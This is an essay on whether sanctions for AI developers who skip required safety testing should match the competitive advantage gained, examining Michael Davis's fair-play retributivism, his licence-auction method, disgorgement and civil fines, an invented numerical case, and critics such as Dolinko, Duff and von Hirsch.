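# Should penalties for AI safety shortcuts match the competitive advantage gained? Michael Davis's theory of punishment applied to AI developers

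## The question and the terms it uses

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to learn what the models can do and how they fail. Testing costs money and takes time, and the time can matter more when several companies sell similar products and the first to release a better one can win customers from the rest. A developer that skips a required test may therefore gain an advantage over competitors that ran theirs. Skipping the test may also harm nobody, or nobody whom a court could identify and connect to the missing test.

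If a regulator later discovers that the developer skipped the test, what should determine the size of the sanction? The usual answer is the harm done, but here there may be none to measure. The philosopher Michael Davis proposed that a crime deserves punishment in proportion to the unfair advantage the criminal takes over people who obey the law. Applied to AI, his theory suggests matching the sanction to the competitive advantage the developer gained by skipping the test, whether or not the model ever did any damage. This is appealing when there is a gain but no victim, though it has some awkward results that appear once the sanction is calculated with actual numbers.

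### Tests, shortcuts and harm

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. A developer might check, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly to include assessments made before or after release, and assessments of a model's weaknesses and likely effects as well as its performance. In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm, often by looking for inputs that cause behaviour the developer does not want, so that the developer finds the faults before others do.

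A *safety shortcut* means skipping or cutting short safety work that a binding rule or reasonable care requires before a developer trains a model further, uses it or releases it. Cancelling an extra test that no rule required and that a careful company would not have run is not a shortcut. If competitors see that shortcuts give an advantage and start taking them too, the result is what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which competition leads companies to cut precautions step by step. They also note that developers currently bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. Other people bear the rest, so a developer that weighs only its own losses and gains will tend to test too little.

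A skipped test might not have caught the fault that later did the damage. Bengio and colleagues point out that test scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. So even when a model causes harm, a court may be unable to say that the developer would have prevented it by doing its duty.

That is one source of *diffuse harm*, which is harm that is spread thinly over many people, that nobody can trace to one act, or that exists only as a raised risk. A faulty model might cost each of its users a couple of dollars, too little for any of them to pursue. An untested model and five others might each contribute to a wave of online fraud. A model that could have helped somebody build a weapon, but so far has not, has only made the danger higher for a time than it should have been. Philosophers disagree about whether living through such a period already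 makes people worse off, but the term covers this case because a regulator has to decide what to do about it.

### Davis and deserved punishment

Davis is a professor emeritus at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, where he began teaching in 1986. His university profile, Illinois Tech's *Michael Davis*, lists engineering ethics and punishment theory among his research interests, and his books include *To Make the Punishment Fit the Crime* (1992) and *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998). He developed his account of unfair advantage for criminal punishment, specifically to work out how heavy the penalty for a given crime should be. He did not have regulatory fines on technology companies in mind.

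The account belongs to *retributivism*, the view that what a wrongdoer deserves both justifies punishment and limits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) divides the view into three claims. The first is that people who commit certain wrongs, above all serious crimes, deserve a proportionate punishment. The second is that it is good in itself for a legitimate authority to punish them this way. The third is that it is wrong to punish the innocent intentionally or the guilty disproportionately. Under the third claim, a regulator cannot justify a ruinous fine on one developer merely because it would frighten the industry into testing properly. The fine must also be no more than that developer deserves.

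Any such theory needs a way to measure how serious a wrong is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retributivists ordinarily measure this by the harm the wrongdoer causes or risks. Davis measures it by the advantage the wrongdoer takes. He reasons that a lawbreaker takes the benefits of shared rules while refusing their burdens, and he estimates the size of that advantage by imagining an auction of licences to commit crimes.

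Davis uses "advantage" to mean the value of being free to break a rule that others keep. This differs from the *actual gain*, which is the money, time or market share that a particular violation brought in. A burglar who opens an empty safe gains nothing, but he has taken the same liberty as one who opens a full safe. An order stripping a company of its profits therefore does not automatically carry out Davis's idea, although both consider the wrongdoer's benefit rather than the victim's loss.

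Applying a theory of criminal desert to a company that skipped a test raises two further difficulties. The first is whether a corporation can deserve anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides that question into whether the entity can be responsible for wrongdoing and whether it can understand a punishment as condemnation instead of as a mere cost. A board of directors can presumably understand a public rebuke, but a finance department may well treat the fine as another expense. The second difficulty is that retributivists are most comfortable punishing intentional violations of important rights, such as murder. Punishment becomes more controversial as the offence is less closely linked to a violated right and the offender's state of mind is less blameworthy, and both can be true of breaking a testing rule.

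### Five kinds of payment

Many payments that companies make for misconduct are not criminal punishments. Five kinds of payment matter, and they differ in who receives the money and what determines the amount.

| Payment | Who pays | Who receives it | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Whoever is liable for the loss, or an insurer | The people who suffered the loss | The victims' loss |
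| Civil fine | Whoever broke the rule; no criminal conviction needed | The state, which may pass some of it on to victims | A statute, usually with a cap; blame and deterrence weigh heavily |
| Criminal fine | A convicted offender | The state | The seriousness of the crime and the offender's guilt, within legal limits |
| Punitive damages | A defendant who loses a private lawsuit over especially bad conduct | Usually the person who sued, on top of compensation | How blameworthy the conduct was, and what it takes to deter it |
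| Disgorgement | A wrongdoer who profited | As a rule, the people wronged | The wrongdoer's net profit from the wrong |

A *harm-based sanction* is a payment set by the loss or expected loss to others, and compensation is the clearest example. A *gain-based sanction* is a payment set by what the wrongdoer gained, and disgorgement is the clearest example. In *Disgorgement for Accidents*, Cooter and Porat (2014) explain that a person who causes an accident usually pays the victim's loss, while a person who commits an intentional wrong gives up the gain. They propose extending disgorgement to accidents. A safety shortcut doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the developer skips the test on purpose but does not intend the harm that may follow.

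The two measures give different amounts whenever somebody profits from a wrong without making anyone poorer. If a haulier drives trucks across a neighbour's empty field without permission, he saves the cost of a long detour but the neighbour loses nothing, so compensation for loss is zero. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a case about fraud in cheap shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, wanted more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, who objected that it had no evidence that investors lost money. The justices ruled unanimously that the SEC didn't need such evidence. When a wrongdoer has gained and nobody is financially worse off, courts applying these principles have traditionally taken the gain away rather than let him keep it.

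Disgorgement has limits that matter for AI. The amount may not exceed net profit, which is revenue less legitimate costs. The defendant must also have invaded somebody's legally protected interests, though that person need not have lost money. The money is meant for the people wronged, and the U.S. Supreme Court has left open whether the SEC may seek disgorgement when it cannot feasibly distribute the proceeds to investors. When a developer skips a safety test, it is far from obvious whom it has wronged. Disgorgement can still involve large sums. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, put the SEC's orders for disgorgement and interest at $10.8 billion in the 2025 financial year, with a large share from one long-running case.

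Civil fines do not need a victim in the same way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a dispute over whether a fund manager accused of fraud was entitled to a jury, the U.S. Supreme Court majority used a payment's purpose to decide whether it was a punishment. A payment that only restores the earlier state of affairs is a remedy, and one that serves to punish or deter is a penalty. The SEC's fines were penalties because they depend on culpability and the need for deterrence, and because the agency has no duty to give the money to victims. It can impose them even when no investor has lost money. A large gain can move an offender into the highest of three penalty bands, but so can a large loss to others or a significant risk of one. The gain is therefore one of several considerations and does not determine the amount of the fine.

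A regulator can also combine these payments. The SEC's order in that case included a $300,000 civil fine and required the manager's firm to disgorge earnings, although the courts set the order aside because there had been no jury. Taking back a gain is a separate act from punishing the person who took it. A developer that hands over its exact profit ends up roughly where it would have been had it run the tests. How far a disgorgement order could carry out Davis's theory depends partly on whether giving up that profit already counts as punishment, or whether punishment starts only when the developer pays more than it gained.

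### An invented case

Suppose a developer must complete eight weeks of evaluations and red-teaming before releasing a new model, but skips them. It saves $20 million in testing costs and earns $180 million in extra profit by releasing the model eight weeks early. Of that profit, $120 million comes at the expense of rivals and $60 million does not. The developer's gain is the saving plus the extra profit, or $200 million.

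The shortcut also adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

That amount is an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the added danger causes no loss, and in the remaining case the loss is a thousand times larger than the average. The developer has a one in four chance of being sanctioned, since a regulator may never learn of the missing tests or may be unable to prove what happened.

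Two variants each change one side of the case. In the thin-loss variant, the gain stays at $200 million, but the remote chance of disaster is replaced by a certain loss of $2 for each of 50 million users, which also adds up to $100 million. In the cheap-test variant, the harm is still a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, but the skipped test would have cost only $200,000 and skipping it brought no extra sales.

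| | Main case | Thin-loss variant | Cheap-test variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cost saved | $20 million | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Extra profit | $180 million | $180 million | None |
| Total gain | $200 million | $200 million | $200,000 |
| Form of the harm | 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss | $2 lost by each of 50 million users | 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss |
| Harm or expected harm | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
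| Chance of a sanction | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

A real regulator's figures would be far less certain than these. The testing cost is the easiest to find, since the developer would have budgets and invoices for similar work. The extra profit is harder to estimate because it depends on how sales would have gone had the developer waited. The probability of disaster is the least certain figure. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks. This uncertainty is a large part of the case for basing the penalty on the gain instead.

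In the main case, a sanction equal to the gain would be twice the expected harm, which many people may think is about right for a company that knowingly risked other people's safety. In the cheap-test variant, the developer would pay $200,000 under the same rule for exposing the public to an expected loss 500 times as large.

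## Why breaking a shared rule might deserve punishment

The $200,000 penalty in the cheap-test variant looks absurd if punishment is a response to danger. Fair-play theory, the kind of retributivism that Davis holds, treats punishment as a response to unfairness instead. The claim that a developer deserves a sanction in proportion to its competitive advantage depends on some version of that theory being true. Otherwise, the only reason to use the advantage is that regulators find it easier to estimate than harm.

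### From shared benefits to punishment

The philosopher Herbert Morris set out the argument in "Persons and Punishment" (1968). He began with the core rules of the criminal law, which forbid violence and deception. Everybody benefits when people keep these rules, because each person can live without interference from the rest. But people must sometimes hold back when they would rather not, and everyone who obeys carries that burden. A lawbreaker drops the burden but is still protected by other people's obedience, which gives him an advantage over them. Morris concluded that the balance is not restored until punishment removes this advantage, a step he described as "exacting the debt".

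Tax evasion is the clearest example. Taxpayers pay for roads that they all use, and an evader uses the same roads but keeps the money he owed.

The idea behind the first steps is older than Morris's paper. Duus-Otterström recounts in *Fair play retributivism and the problem of punishment* that H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who limit their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise acquire a right to "a similar submission" from those who benefit, when their turn comes. John Rawls described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. In a passage that Brucato and Jovchevski quote, he held that a person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty of fair play to do his part.

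Hart and Rawls were explaining why people should obey the law. A right to someone's obedience doesn't by itself include a right to punish him for disobeying, so Morris needed a further step. Jeffrie Murphy, who took up the theory in 1973, tried to supply it by imagining people who meet to choose the rules they will live under. He argued that they would choose punishment as the most rational way to deal with those who break rules that benefit everyone. The offender can therefore be said to have willed his own punishment, even if he objects to it when he is sentenced.

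### What the lawbreaker gains

Morris's argument depends heavily on the word "advantage", and Richard Burgh's "Do the Guilty Deserve Punishment?" (1982) separates four things it could mean. Bayern (2009), in *The Significance of Private Burdens and Lost Benefits for a Fair-Play Analysis*, discusses two at length: the offender's enjoyment of the crime, and "a bit more freedom than others". Enjoyment can include the money, the thrill of the act and the satisfaction of getting away with it. The other two meanings concern the bargain that the offender breaks. He may be enjoying the protection of other people's obedience without doing his share, or he may be escaping the general burden of obeying the law. How a murderer's advantage ranks against a tax evader's depends greatly on which of the four meanings is used.

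| What the advantage might be | The murderer | The tax evader | Which crime comes out worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the crime and its proceeds | May gain nothing, if he killed in a moment of anger | Keeps the unpaid tax | Often tax evasion |
| A bit more freedom than others | Takes a freedom that few people want | Takes a freedom that many people want | Tax evasion, if demand sets the value of the freedom |
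| Protection that he doesn't pay for | Other people refrain from killing him | Other people fund the services he uses | Murder, because staying alive is worth more |
| Escape from the burden of obeying the law | Refuses the general burden | Refuses the same general burden | Neither |

Measuring the unfair advantage by what the offender actually gains is the easiest of these approaches to understand, but the hardest to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Burgh's comparison of violence with fraud. A successful fraud may benefit the offender much more than a killing would, yet most people consider the killing the worse crime. A botched robbery would also deserve little or no punishment on this measure, because the robber gained little or nothing.

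The protection reading ranks murder as most people would, but it doesn't cover every crime. Burgh raised the case of cruelty to animals, which seems to involve no unfairness to other people. A man who beats his dog doesn't rely on the rule against beating dogs for his own safety.

If the advantage is escape from the general burden of obeying the law, it is the same for every crime and can't be used to rank them. Burgh quoted Murphy's own remark that "unfairness is unfairness, murder being no more unfair than robbery". Burgh concluded that this version of the theory could explain why the guilty deserve punishment, but not how much they deserve.

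The remaining meaning, extra freedom, is the closest to Davis's. David Dolinko, in "Some Thoughts about Retributivism" (1991), doubted that the offender gains any freedom at all, because a person who breaks a law must already have been able to break it, as were the people who chose not to. Bayern finds the force of this objection unclear. Everyone may have the physical ability to steal, but only the thief acts as though the rule did not apply to him. Similarly, a developer that releases an untested model has the same ability to do so as its competitors, but it uses that ability and they do not.

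### Tax evasion and murder

In his better-known objection, Dolinko grants that the offender gains some extra freedom but questions how much. If the offender gains freedom from the particular rule he breaks, the size of the gain seems to depend on how heavily that rule burdens everyone else, and a rule burdens only people who would like to break it. Most people don't want to kill anyone, but many would like to pay less tax. By this measure, as Duus-Otterström puts it, a crime is worse the more it tempts people, and tax evasion is worse than murder.

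Suppose instead that the offender gains freedom from the general rule against breaking the law. Every crime then brings the same advantage. *Rescuing Fair-Play as a Justification for Punishment* (Stichter, 2010) quotes a passage from Dolinko in which large-scale cocaine smuggling therefore deserves the same punishment as speeding or destroying birds' nests in a public cemetery.

Stichter takes one reply from Wojciech Sadurski, which answers the complaint that a law against murder places no burden on decent people. The reply is that a law can burden people who don't feel burdened, because a person who is forbidden to kill has fewer options than a person who is allowed to, even if he would never kill. But this doesn't establish how much an unwanted option is worth, and without some way of valuing options the theory again comes close to treating all crimes alike.

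Stichter replies that both sides have confused two questions that a theory of punishment has to answer. The first is what all crimes have in common that makes punishment appropriate, and the answer can be unfairness. The second is why some crimes deserve more punishment than others, and there is no reason to expect the same answer. The severity of the penalty can come from whatever led legislators to make the conduct a crime. Murder and tax evasion are both unfair, but murder deserves more punishment because killing is much worse than underpaying the state.

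I think this is a good defence of fair play as a reason to punish.

It gives much less support to the view that the advantage gained should set the size of the penalty. Legislators would require tests of AI models mainly because untested models are dangerous. If the reasons for the rule determine the penalty, the hypothetical developer's penalty should start from the $100 million of expected harm rather than its $200 million gain.

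Morris wanted punishment to match the offender's advantage, but he included harm in his measure of that advantage. In a passage quoted in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment* (Dagger, 2011), he measured it partly by "the seriousness of the interest invaded" and partly by the offender's state of mind. Murder then ranks above tax evasion because life matters more than revenue, so the size of the advantage depends in large part on what the victim loses. Davis's imagined auction is an attempt to measure advantage without relying on the victim's loss.

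### What is wrong with violence

Even if the theory ranked every crime correctly, it might do so for the wrong reason. Murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and it seems perverse to explain the killer's punishment by the advantage he took over everyone who refrained from killing. Jean Hampton called this picture of crime "repulsive". She argued that people who value decent relations with others don't regard the laws against rape or extortion as constraints they would escape if they could.

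Antony Duff distinguished acts that are wrong before any law forbids them, such as murder, from acts that are wrong only because a rule exists, such as driving on the left in a country that drives on the right. He accepted that unfairness can explain what is wrong with the second kind. His objection was that fair-play theorists treat violence as if it belonged to that kind too.

Stichter answers that many serious wrongs are not crimes. Betraying a close friend is wrong in itself, but nobody goes to prison for it. Murder, like tax evasion and unlike betrayal, breaks a public rule that others keep. Unfairness can therefore help explain why the state may punish a murderer, even if unfairness isn't the worst thing about murder.

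Dagger brings fair play closer to Hampton's theory, which holds that a criminal implicitly claims to be worth more than the victim and that punishment denies the claim. Hampton extended this to tax evaders, who act as if they mattered more than the people whose cooperation they exploit. Dagger argues that this reasoning also supports fair play, because if free riding shows contempt for other people, it differs from violence only in degree. He adds that Hampton needs to explain why the state may punish on the victim's behalf, whereas under fair play the state may punish because it maintains the cooperative system that the offender abused.

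Dagger's reply makes the fair-play theory more humane, but an offender's contempt need not match the advantage he gains. A killer, for example, may show total contempt for his victim and gain nothing. If his contempt determines what he deserves, the size of his advantage hardly matters.

### Whether punishment takes the advantage away

Morris's conclusion also holds only if punishment removes something, and it isn't obvious what a prison sentence removes. It doesn't put the thief in the position of someone who resisted the temptation to steal, or give honest people back the chances they passed up.

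Bayern points out that an advantage can disappear between the crime and the sentence. If a thief's advantage is the $200 he stole, and he loses it on the way home, he has no advantage left for punishment to remove. A thief who gambles the money away had a chance of winning, but that chance is also gone by the time of the trial. An offender with enough money could end the case for punishment halfway through a prison term by paying everything back. Bayern regards a purely material view of advantage as plainly incomplete, but he argues that a similar problem can arise with enjoyment, because it fades.

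One answer is that punishment imposes a burden in place of the one the offender refused, rather than taking away what he gained. Stichter describes the offender as choosing the burden of punishment over the burden of self-restraint. This avoids the problem of the vanished $200, because the thief refused the burden of self-restraint no matter what happened to the money.

Peter Westen's defence also changes the account of the benefit. Westen (2015) argues in *Retributive Desert as Fair Play* that Morris's critics never addressed the theory in its strongest form, and that paying back a debt is an apt description of deserving to suffer for wrongdoing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of his work, the benefit is the opportunity to live in a reasonably secure society. The offender wrongly refuses the burdens that make this security possible, and punishment takes away a benefit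 to which he has lost his fair claim. On this reading, it no longer matters whether he gained from the crime.

Duus-Otterström reaches a similar conclusion in a later chapter on crimes that bring the offender no benefit. Such crimes are a direct problem for traditional versions of fair play, which rely on the offender gaining from the offence. They are less of a problem for versions in which the offender loses his entitlement to the benefits of the legal order.

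Westen's version still needs a way to set the amount of punishment. If punishment should increase with how much someone shirked his burden, that could depend on the harm he caused or risked, the benefit he received, or how hard it would have been to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that only harm, combined with the offender's state of mind, fits the usual retributive idea of proportion, while Westen's reading seems to point to one of the other two measures.

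More recent critics, Brucato and Jovchevski, share the concern with fairness but don't think it justifies punishment, which they define as hardship the state intentionally imposes. They imagine a judge who sends a bank robber to prison for three years solely to recover the freedom he wrongly took. The judge foresees that the robber will suffer but doesn't intend it, so by their definition the sentence isn't punishment. They also deny that hardship is the only way to restore a fair balance, and would start with the disadvantages a crime imposes on victims, community trust and the state's authority.

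Much of this depends on a contested distinction between what a judge intends and what the judge only foresees, which may not matter to a prisoner. The second argument is harder to dismiss when the offender is a company. A developer's gain is largely money, which a court can take back, whereas it cannot undo a killing. But if handing over the gain restores the balance, fairness alone may justify disgorgement and no further penalty. *The Errors of Retributivism* (Bagaric and Amarasekara, 2000) goes further and concludes that none of the leading retributive theories, including unfair advantage, justifies punishment.

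Dagger's version gives one reason for punishment to do more than take back the gain. He thinks it should also assure people who obey the law that others won't exploit them. Punishment for this purpose still requires an offence, but the penalty can then take account of its future effects as well as the offence itself.

### Rules that competitors must all keep

The objections about murder are much weaker when the offence is breaking a testing rule. Dagger gives tax evasion, shoplifting and speeding as examples of crimes that fit fair play easily, and Duff concedes that unfairness can explain offences that exist only because of a rule. Skipping a required eight weeks of testing before releasing a model is much like these offences. There is no moral reason to require eight weeks instead of seven, but once competitors have accepted the delay, a developer that ignores it takes advantage of their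 compliance.

Appealing to temptation is also less of a problem here than it was in the comparison between murder and tax evasion. Keeping the rule is a burden because a developer could make money by breaking it. Every competitor is tempted to release earlier, so we don't have to assume that ordinary people struggle against a desire to kill.

The argument still depends on facts about the industry. Hart's principle gives a claim to those who have submitted to the rules, so a developer takes no unfair advantage of competitors that are skipping the same tests. The rule must also benefit the companies it binds, perhaps by preserving public trust in their products or by sparing them the race to the bottom that Bengio and colleagues describe. Murphy concluded that existing societies were too unjust to have a right to punish without radical reform. A smaller version of his worry applies to a testing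 rule that burdens some competitors heavily and others hardly at all.

A testing rule is also not purely a convention, because exposing strangers to a serious danger is wrong even if no statute requires eight weeks of tests. Those strangers have a complaint that has nothing to do with competition. The cheap-test variant remains troubling because the developer, though it took little from competitors that ran the test, put the public in as much danger as the developer in the main case did.

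In the main case, though, fair play gives a clearer measure than it does for most crimes. By skipping the tests, the developer saved the $200 million that compliance would have cost, so its gain equals the burden it refused. In a murder case, any profit the killer made is almost no guide to how hard it would have been for him not to kill.

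## How Davis sets the punishment by auctioning licences

Retributivists agree that punishment should be in proportion to the crime, but they have found it hard to say what that requires. Ridge, in *If the price is right*, mentions Kenneth Payne, whom a Texas court sentenced to 16 years in prison for stealing a Snickers bar worth a dollar. Davis needed a way to set penalties for both murder and tax evasion that didn't depend on what either criminal gained.

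Almost anyone can see that 16 years is too long, but the right sentence is much harder to determine. Ridge rejects the oldest answer, "an eye for an eye", because a state would debase itself by raping rapists and because the rule has no intelligible application to a crime like treason. Philosophers who defend the rule usually add qualifications that are either ad hoc or too metaphorical to help. Ridge is intrigued by Davis's claim to offer something more precise.

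In "How to Make the Punishment Fit the Crime" (1983), Davis proposed a seven-step method that a legislature could follow to set penalties. He also described an imaginary auction that is supposed to explain why these penalties match the unfair advantage that criminals take.

### The seven steps

The method sets the penalties that a statute attaches to each crime. In order, the legislature would:

1. List the penalties that criminal courts could impose, meaning evils that a rational person would risk only for some substantial benefit.
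2. Strike out the inhumane ones.
3. Sort the remaining penalties into types, such as fines and prison terms, rank them within each type, and combine the rankings into one scale.
4. List the crimes.
5. Sort the crimes into types, rank them within each type by what rational people most fear, and combine those rankings into a second scale.
6. Match the most severe penalty with the most serious crime and the least severe penalty with the least serious crime, then match the rest in order.
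7. Place any new crime or penalty on its scale in the same way.

The second step means a torturer doesn't deserve torture. The scale of penalties ends at the most severe humane one, and the worst crime gets that penalty however terrible the crime was.

The fifth step is the most important. To compare two crimes, the legislature asks which one a rational person would rather risk suffering. Suppose a thief takes a wallet from an unattended coat, and a robber takes an identical wallet by threatening its owner with a knife. The owner loses the same amount either way, but any sensible person would rather face the theft, so robbery ranks higher. If the only crimes were theft, robbery and murder, and the only penalties were a fine, a year in prison and ten years in prison, theft would get the fine, robbery the year and murder the ten years.

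Davis sorts crimes into types because real criminal codes contain hundreds of offences, many of which are hard to compare directly. In 1993 he explained that two crimes belong to the same type if a potential criminal with a certain motive could choose either. Somebody who wants money might consider both theft and robbery, for example, but somebody who wants to hurt a neighbour wouldn't normally consider tax evasion.

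Davis used a chain of comparisons to answer Dolinko's complaint that fair play makes tax evasion worse than murder. Most people would rather be robbed at gunpoint than murdered, so murder ranks above armed robbery. Most people would also rather suffer tax evasion than armed robbery, so armed robbery ranks above tax evasion. Murder therefore ranks above tax evasion, although the legislature never compares the two directly.

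Davis holds that people can suffer tax evasion through a government they care about, just as they can suffer a robbery through a relative. This is one way in which fear of a crime covers more than direct harm to a victim. He argued against measuring desert by harm in "Harm and Retribution" (1986) and summarised the argument in *Criminal Desert, Harm and Fairness* (1991).

Davis's main opponent on this point was the legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch. In *Proportionality in the Philosophy of Punishment* (1991), von Hirsch measures the seriousness of a crime by how harmful the conduct is and how culpable the offender is. With Nils Jareborg, he proposed ranking harms by their typical effect on a victim's standard of living, including its non-financial aspects. Davis objected that this works only for crimes with identifiable victims, which he considered a small part of the criminal law. Someone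 who forges a passport may leave nobody measurably worse off, so a standard-of-living test would give little guidance on the forger's sentence.

For violent crimes, the two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. People fear robbery more than theft largely because a robbery is more likely to injure or terrify them, so a legislature that ranks crimes by rational fear will usually have to consider their typical harm first.

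### The market in licences

A legislature could complete all seven steps without asking what advantage a criminal gains by breaking the law, so Davis used an auction to connect the ranking to fair play.

Davis imagines a government that auctions licences to commit crimes. Each licence lets the holder commit one crime of a stated kind without punishment. The government limits the number of licences for each kind of crime according to how much of it society is willing to tolerate. Would-be criminals can bid, as can investors who hope to resell a licence and people who want to keep it out of a criminal's hands.

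Davis argued that in a reasonably fair market, the price of a licence to commit a crime would indicate how much unfair advantage a person takes simply by committing it. The licence holder pays for a liberty that other people don't have. A real criminal takes a similar liberty without paying, so he owes a punishment that corresponds to the price.

Some people in the imaginary society might commit crimes without buying a licence, which Davis calls "poaching". He treats poaching as a separate crime, which the government punishes in the same way whatever licence the poacher should have bought. If a robber who poached got ten years and a thief who poached got one, people would pay extra for a robbery licence to avoid the longer sentence. The price would then partly reflect the punishment that Davis was trying to work out. He suggests that readers who find poaching troublesome assume instead that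 nobody commits a crime without a licence as long as licences aren't too scarce, though he admits this is less plausible.

An example with invented figures shows how the auction sets prices. Ten people each want to commit one theft, and the most each would pay for a licence ranges from $100 to $1,000, in steps of $100. Each would pay $200 less for a licence to commit a robbery, because confronting a victim is dangerous and unpleasant. A licence covers only the crime named on it, and every winning bidder pays the highest losing bid.

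Suppose society will tolerate eight thefts but only two robberies. The eight highest bids for theft range from $1,000 to $300, and the highest losing bid is $200. The two highest bids for robbery are $800 and $700, and the highest losing bid is $600.

| Licences offered | Price of a theft licence | Price of a robbery licence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for theft, 2 for robbery | $200 | $600 |
| 6 for theft, 6 for robbery | $400 | $200 |

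In the first row, a robbery licence costs three times as much as a theft licence, even though every bidder would prefer the theft licence. In the second row, society offers six licences for each crime, and the theft licence costs more. Robbery is the more expensive crime in the first row only because society offers so few robbery licences.

The penalty for poaching also caps licence prices. Suppose every bidder treats the uniform penalty as a $300 cost, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. Nobody would then pay more than $300 for any licence. In the first row, a robbery licence would fall from $600 to $300, while a theft licence would stay at $200. If poaching cost only $100, both licences would sell for $100 and the auction wouldn't rank the crimes. Davis therefore needs either a severe penalty for poaching or his less plausible assumption that nobody poaches.

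### Loot, maximum penalties and harm

Bidders for a theft licence will consider what wallets usually contain, so typical loot influences the price. But the price doesn't depend on what a particular thief gets, so in the example a licence costs $200 whether the stolen wallet holds $5,000 or nothing. Likewise, the hypothetical AI developer's $200 million gain is different from the price that developers would pay for permission to skip the tests.

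Davis holds that a penalty is unjust if it is harsher than it needs to be to take back the advantage that the crime necessarily took. But he denies that taking back advantages is the purpose of every penalty, or of criminal justice as a whole. If criminal justice has a single purpose, he thinks it is probably to preserve social order without limiting liberty more than is reasonable.

The method sets the maximum penalty the law may attach to a crime. A judge may impose less, perhaps out of mercy. Von Hirsch had complained that it was artificial to explain a murderer's sentence only by the advantage he took. Davis agreed, but replied, "So what?" In his view, the advantage explains why the murderer deserves the maximum. The judge may still mention the victim's death when explaining why she showed no mercy, or simply express outrage.

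Davis's theory supports a limit on how much a regulator may punish an AI developer for a safety shortcut, but it doesn't by itself require the regulator to punish up to that limit. This is a weaker conclusion than saying the penalty should match the competitive advantage gained.

Harm also matters more in Davis's theory than the contrast with von Hirsch suggests. Davis acknowledges that the harm a crime does and the rights it violates affect how many licences society would offer. A society that dreads robbery will sell few licences for it, so the price will rise and the unfair advantage will be greater. Harm can therefore still determine which crime ranks higher, but through the supply of licences rather than the victim's side of the calculation.

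### Whether prices would rank crimes correctly

In "Auctions, Lotteries, and the Punishment of Attempts" (1990), Antony Duff doubted that the auction would rank crimes even roughly in order of seriousness. The paper concerned a problem that Davis had used the auction to solve. Many people think a failed murder deserves less punishment than a successful one, though the two offenders may be equally wicked. Davis argued that a licence covering only the attempt would be worth less to somebody who wants the victim dead, so attempts deserve substantially less punishment than completed crimes.

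Davis applied similar reasoning to repeat offenders and concluded that a previous record could justify only a small addition to the punishment for the latest crime. The auction works relatively well in these cases because each compares two versions of the same crime. Bidders want much the same thing from either licence, and it is fairly clear which one they would prefer. The difficulty Duff pointed to is greater when the crimes attract different people for different reasons.

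Davis defended the auction in "Using the Market to Measure Deserved Punishment" (1990) and returned to the complaint about implausible rankings in 1993. His answer relies on the supply of licences and on sorting crimes by type. Thousands of people might want to evade tax for every one who wants to kill, but society would sell far fewer licences to kill. When two crimes have little in common, the legislature can compare them indirectly, through a chain like the one from murder through armed robbery to tax evasion.

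Davis's auction deals with one of von Hirsch's objections better than some other fair-play theories do. Wojciech Sadurski and George Sher held that the criminal's benefit grows with the importance of the right he violates. In response, von Hirsch asks why someone should be freer when he unjustly takes another person's life than when he takes another person's property. In Davis's auction, the murder licence costs more because it is scarce, so he doesn't have to say that killing feels more liberating than stealing.

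Von Hirsch also objected to the use of types. Davis had answered a similar earlier criticism by saying that the crimes belonged to different types, so their seriousness couldn't be compared. Von Hirsch pointed out that a model that rules out such comparisons is even less helpful for deciding how severe penalties should be. The chain of comparisons resolves this problem only when a suitable crime links the two types.

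Davis allowed that some crimes may share a rank, as burglary and blackmail do if rational people have no general reason to prefer the risk of one to the risk of the other. Dolinko replied in 1994 that this would produce many ties. He doubted that a rational person would fear insider trading more or less than bribing a mine-safety inspector or trying to tamper with a jury. Under Davis's method, all three crimes might have to carry the same penalty.

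Dolinko's more awkward example was the murder of a police officer. Davis had argued that a licence to commit manslaughter with a vehicle would be worth less than a licence to commit it by any means, because the restricted licence is less useful. By the same logic, a licence to kill a police officer should be worth less than a licence to kill anyone. It would also be riskier to use, because officers carry guns and their colleagues will search hard for the killer. But the law almost always punishes the murder of an officer more severely than other murders.

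Davis could answer that society would tolerate very few murders of police officers and would sell hardly any licences for them. This may be true, but he could give the same answer whenever the demand for a licence seemed too low. If he can always adjust the supply until the price looks right, the auction can't reveal a mistake in the original ranking.

Ellis, in *Punishment and the Principle of Fair Play* (1997), describes a case in which the supply of licences would set the wrong punishment. If noisy parties became so common that they threatened the social order, society would have reason to offer few licences for them, and the price could become very high. Ellis accepts that noisy parties might then be a more serious problem in some sense, but a single aggravated rape would still be far more serious than a single noisy party.

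The example shows that the auction can rank crimes differently from the method it is supposed to support. A legislature following the seven steps would still rank rape above a noisy party, because any rational person would rather risk living near the party than being raped. The auction might rank the party higher if society had reached the limit of what it could tolerate, because the number of licences depends on the total amount of a crime, even though each penalty is for one offender's act.

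Ellis also complains that Davis keeps using the punishments typically imposed in the United States to judge whether a ranking is correct. He sees little behind this except "a dogged conservatism". The complaint is reasonable because a retributivist should be able to ask whether existing penalties are deserved. Payne's 16 years for the Snickers bar was typical in the sense that an American court imposed it under American law, but that doesn't show what he deserved.

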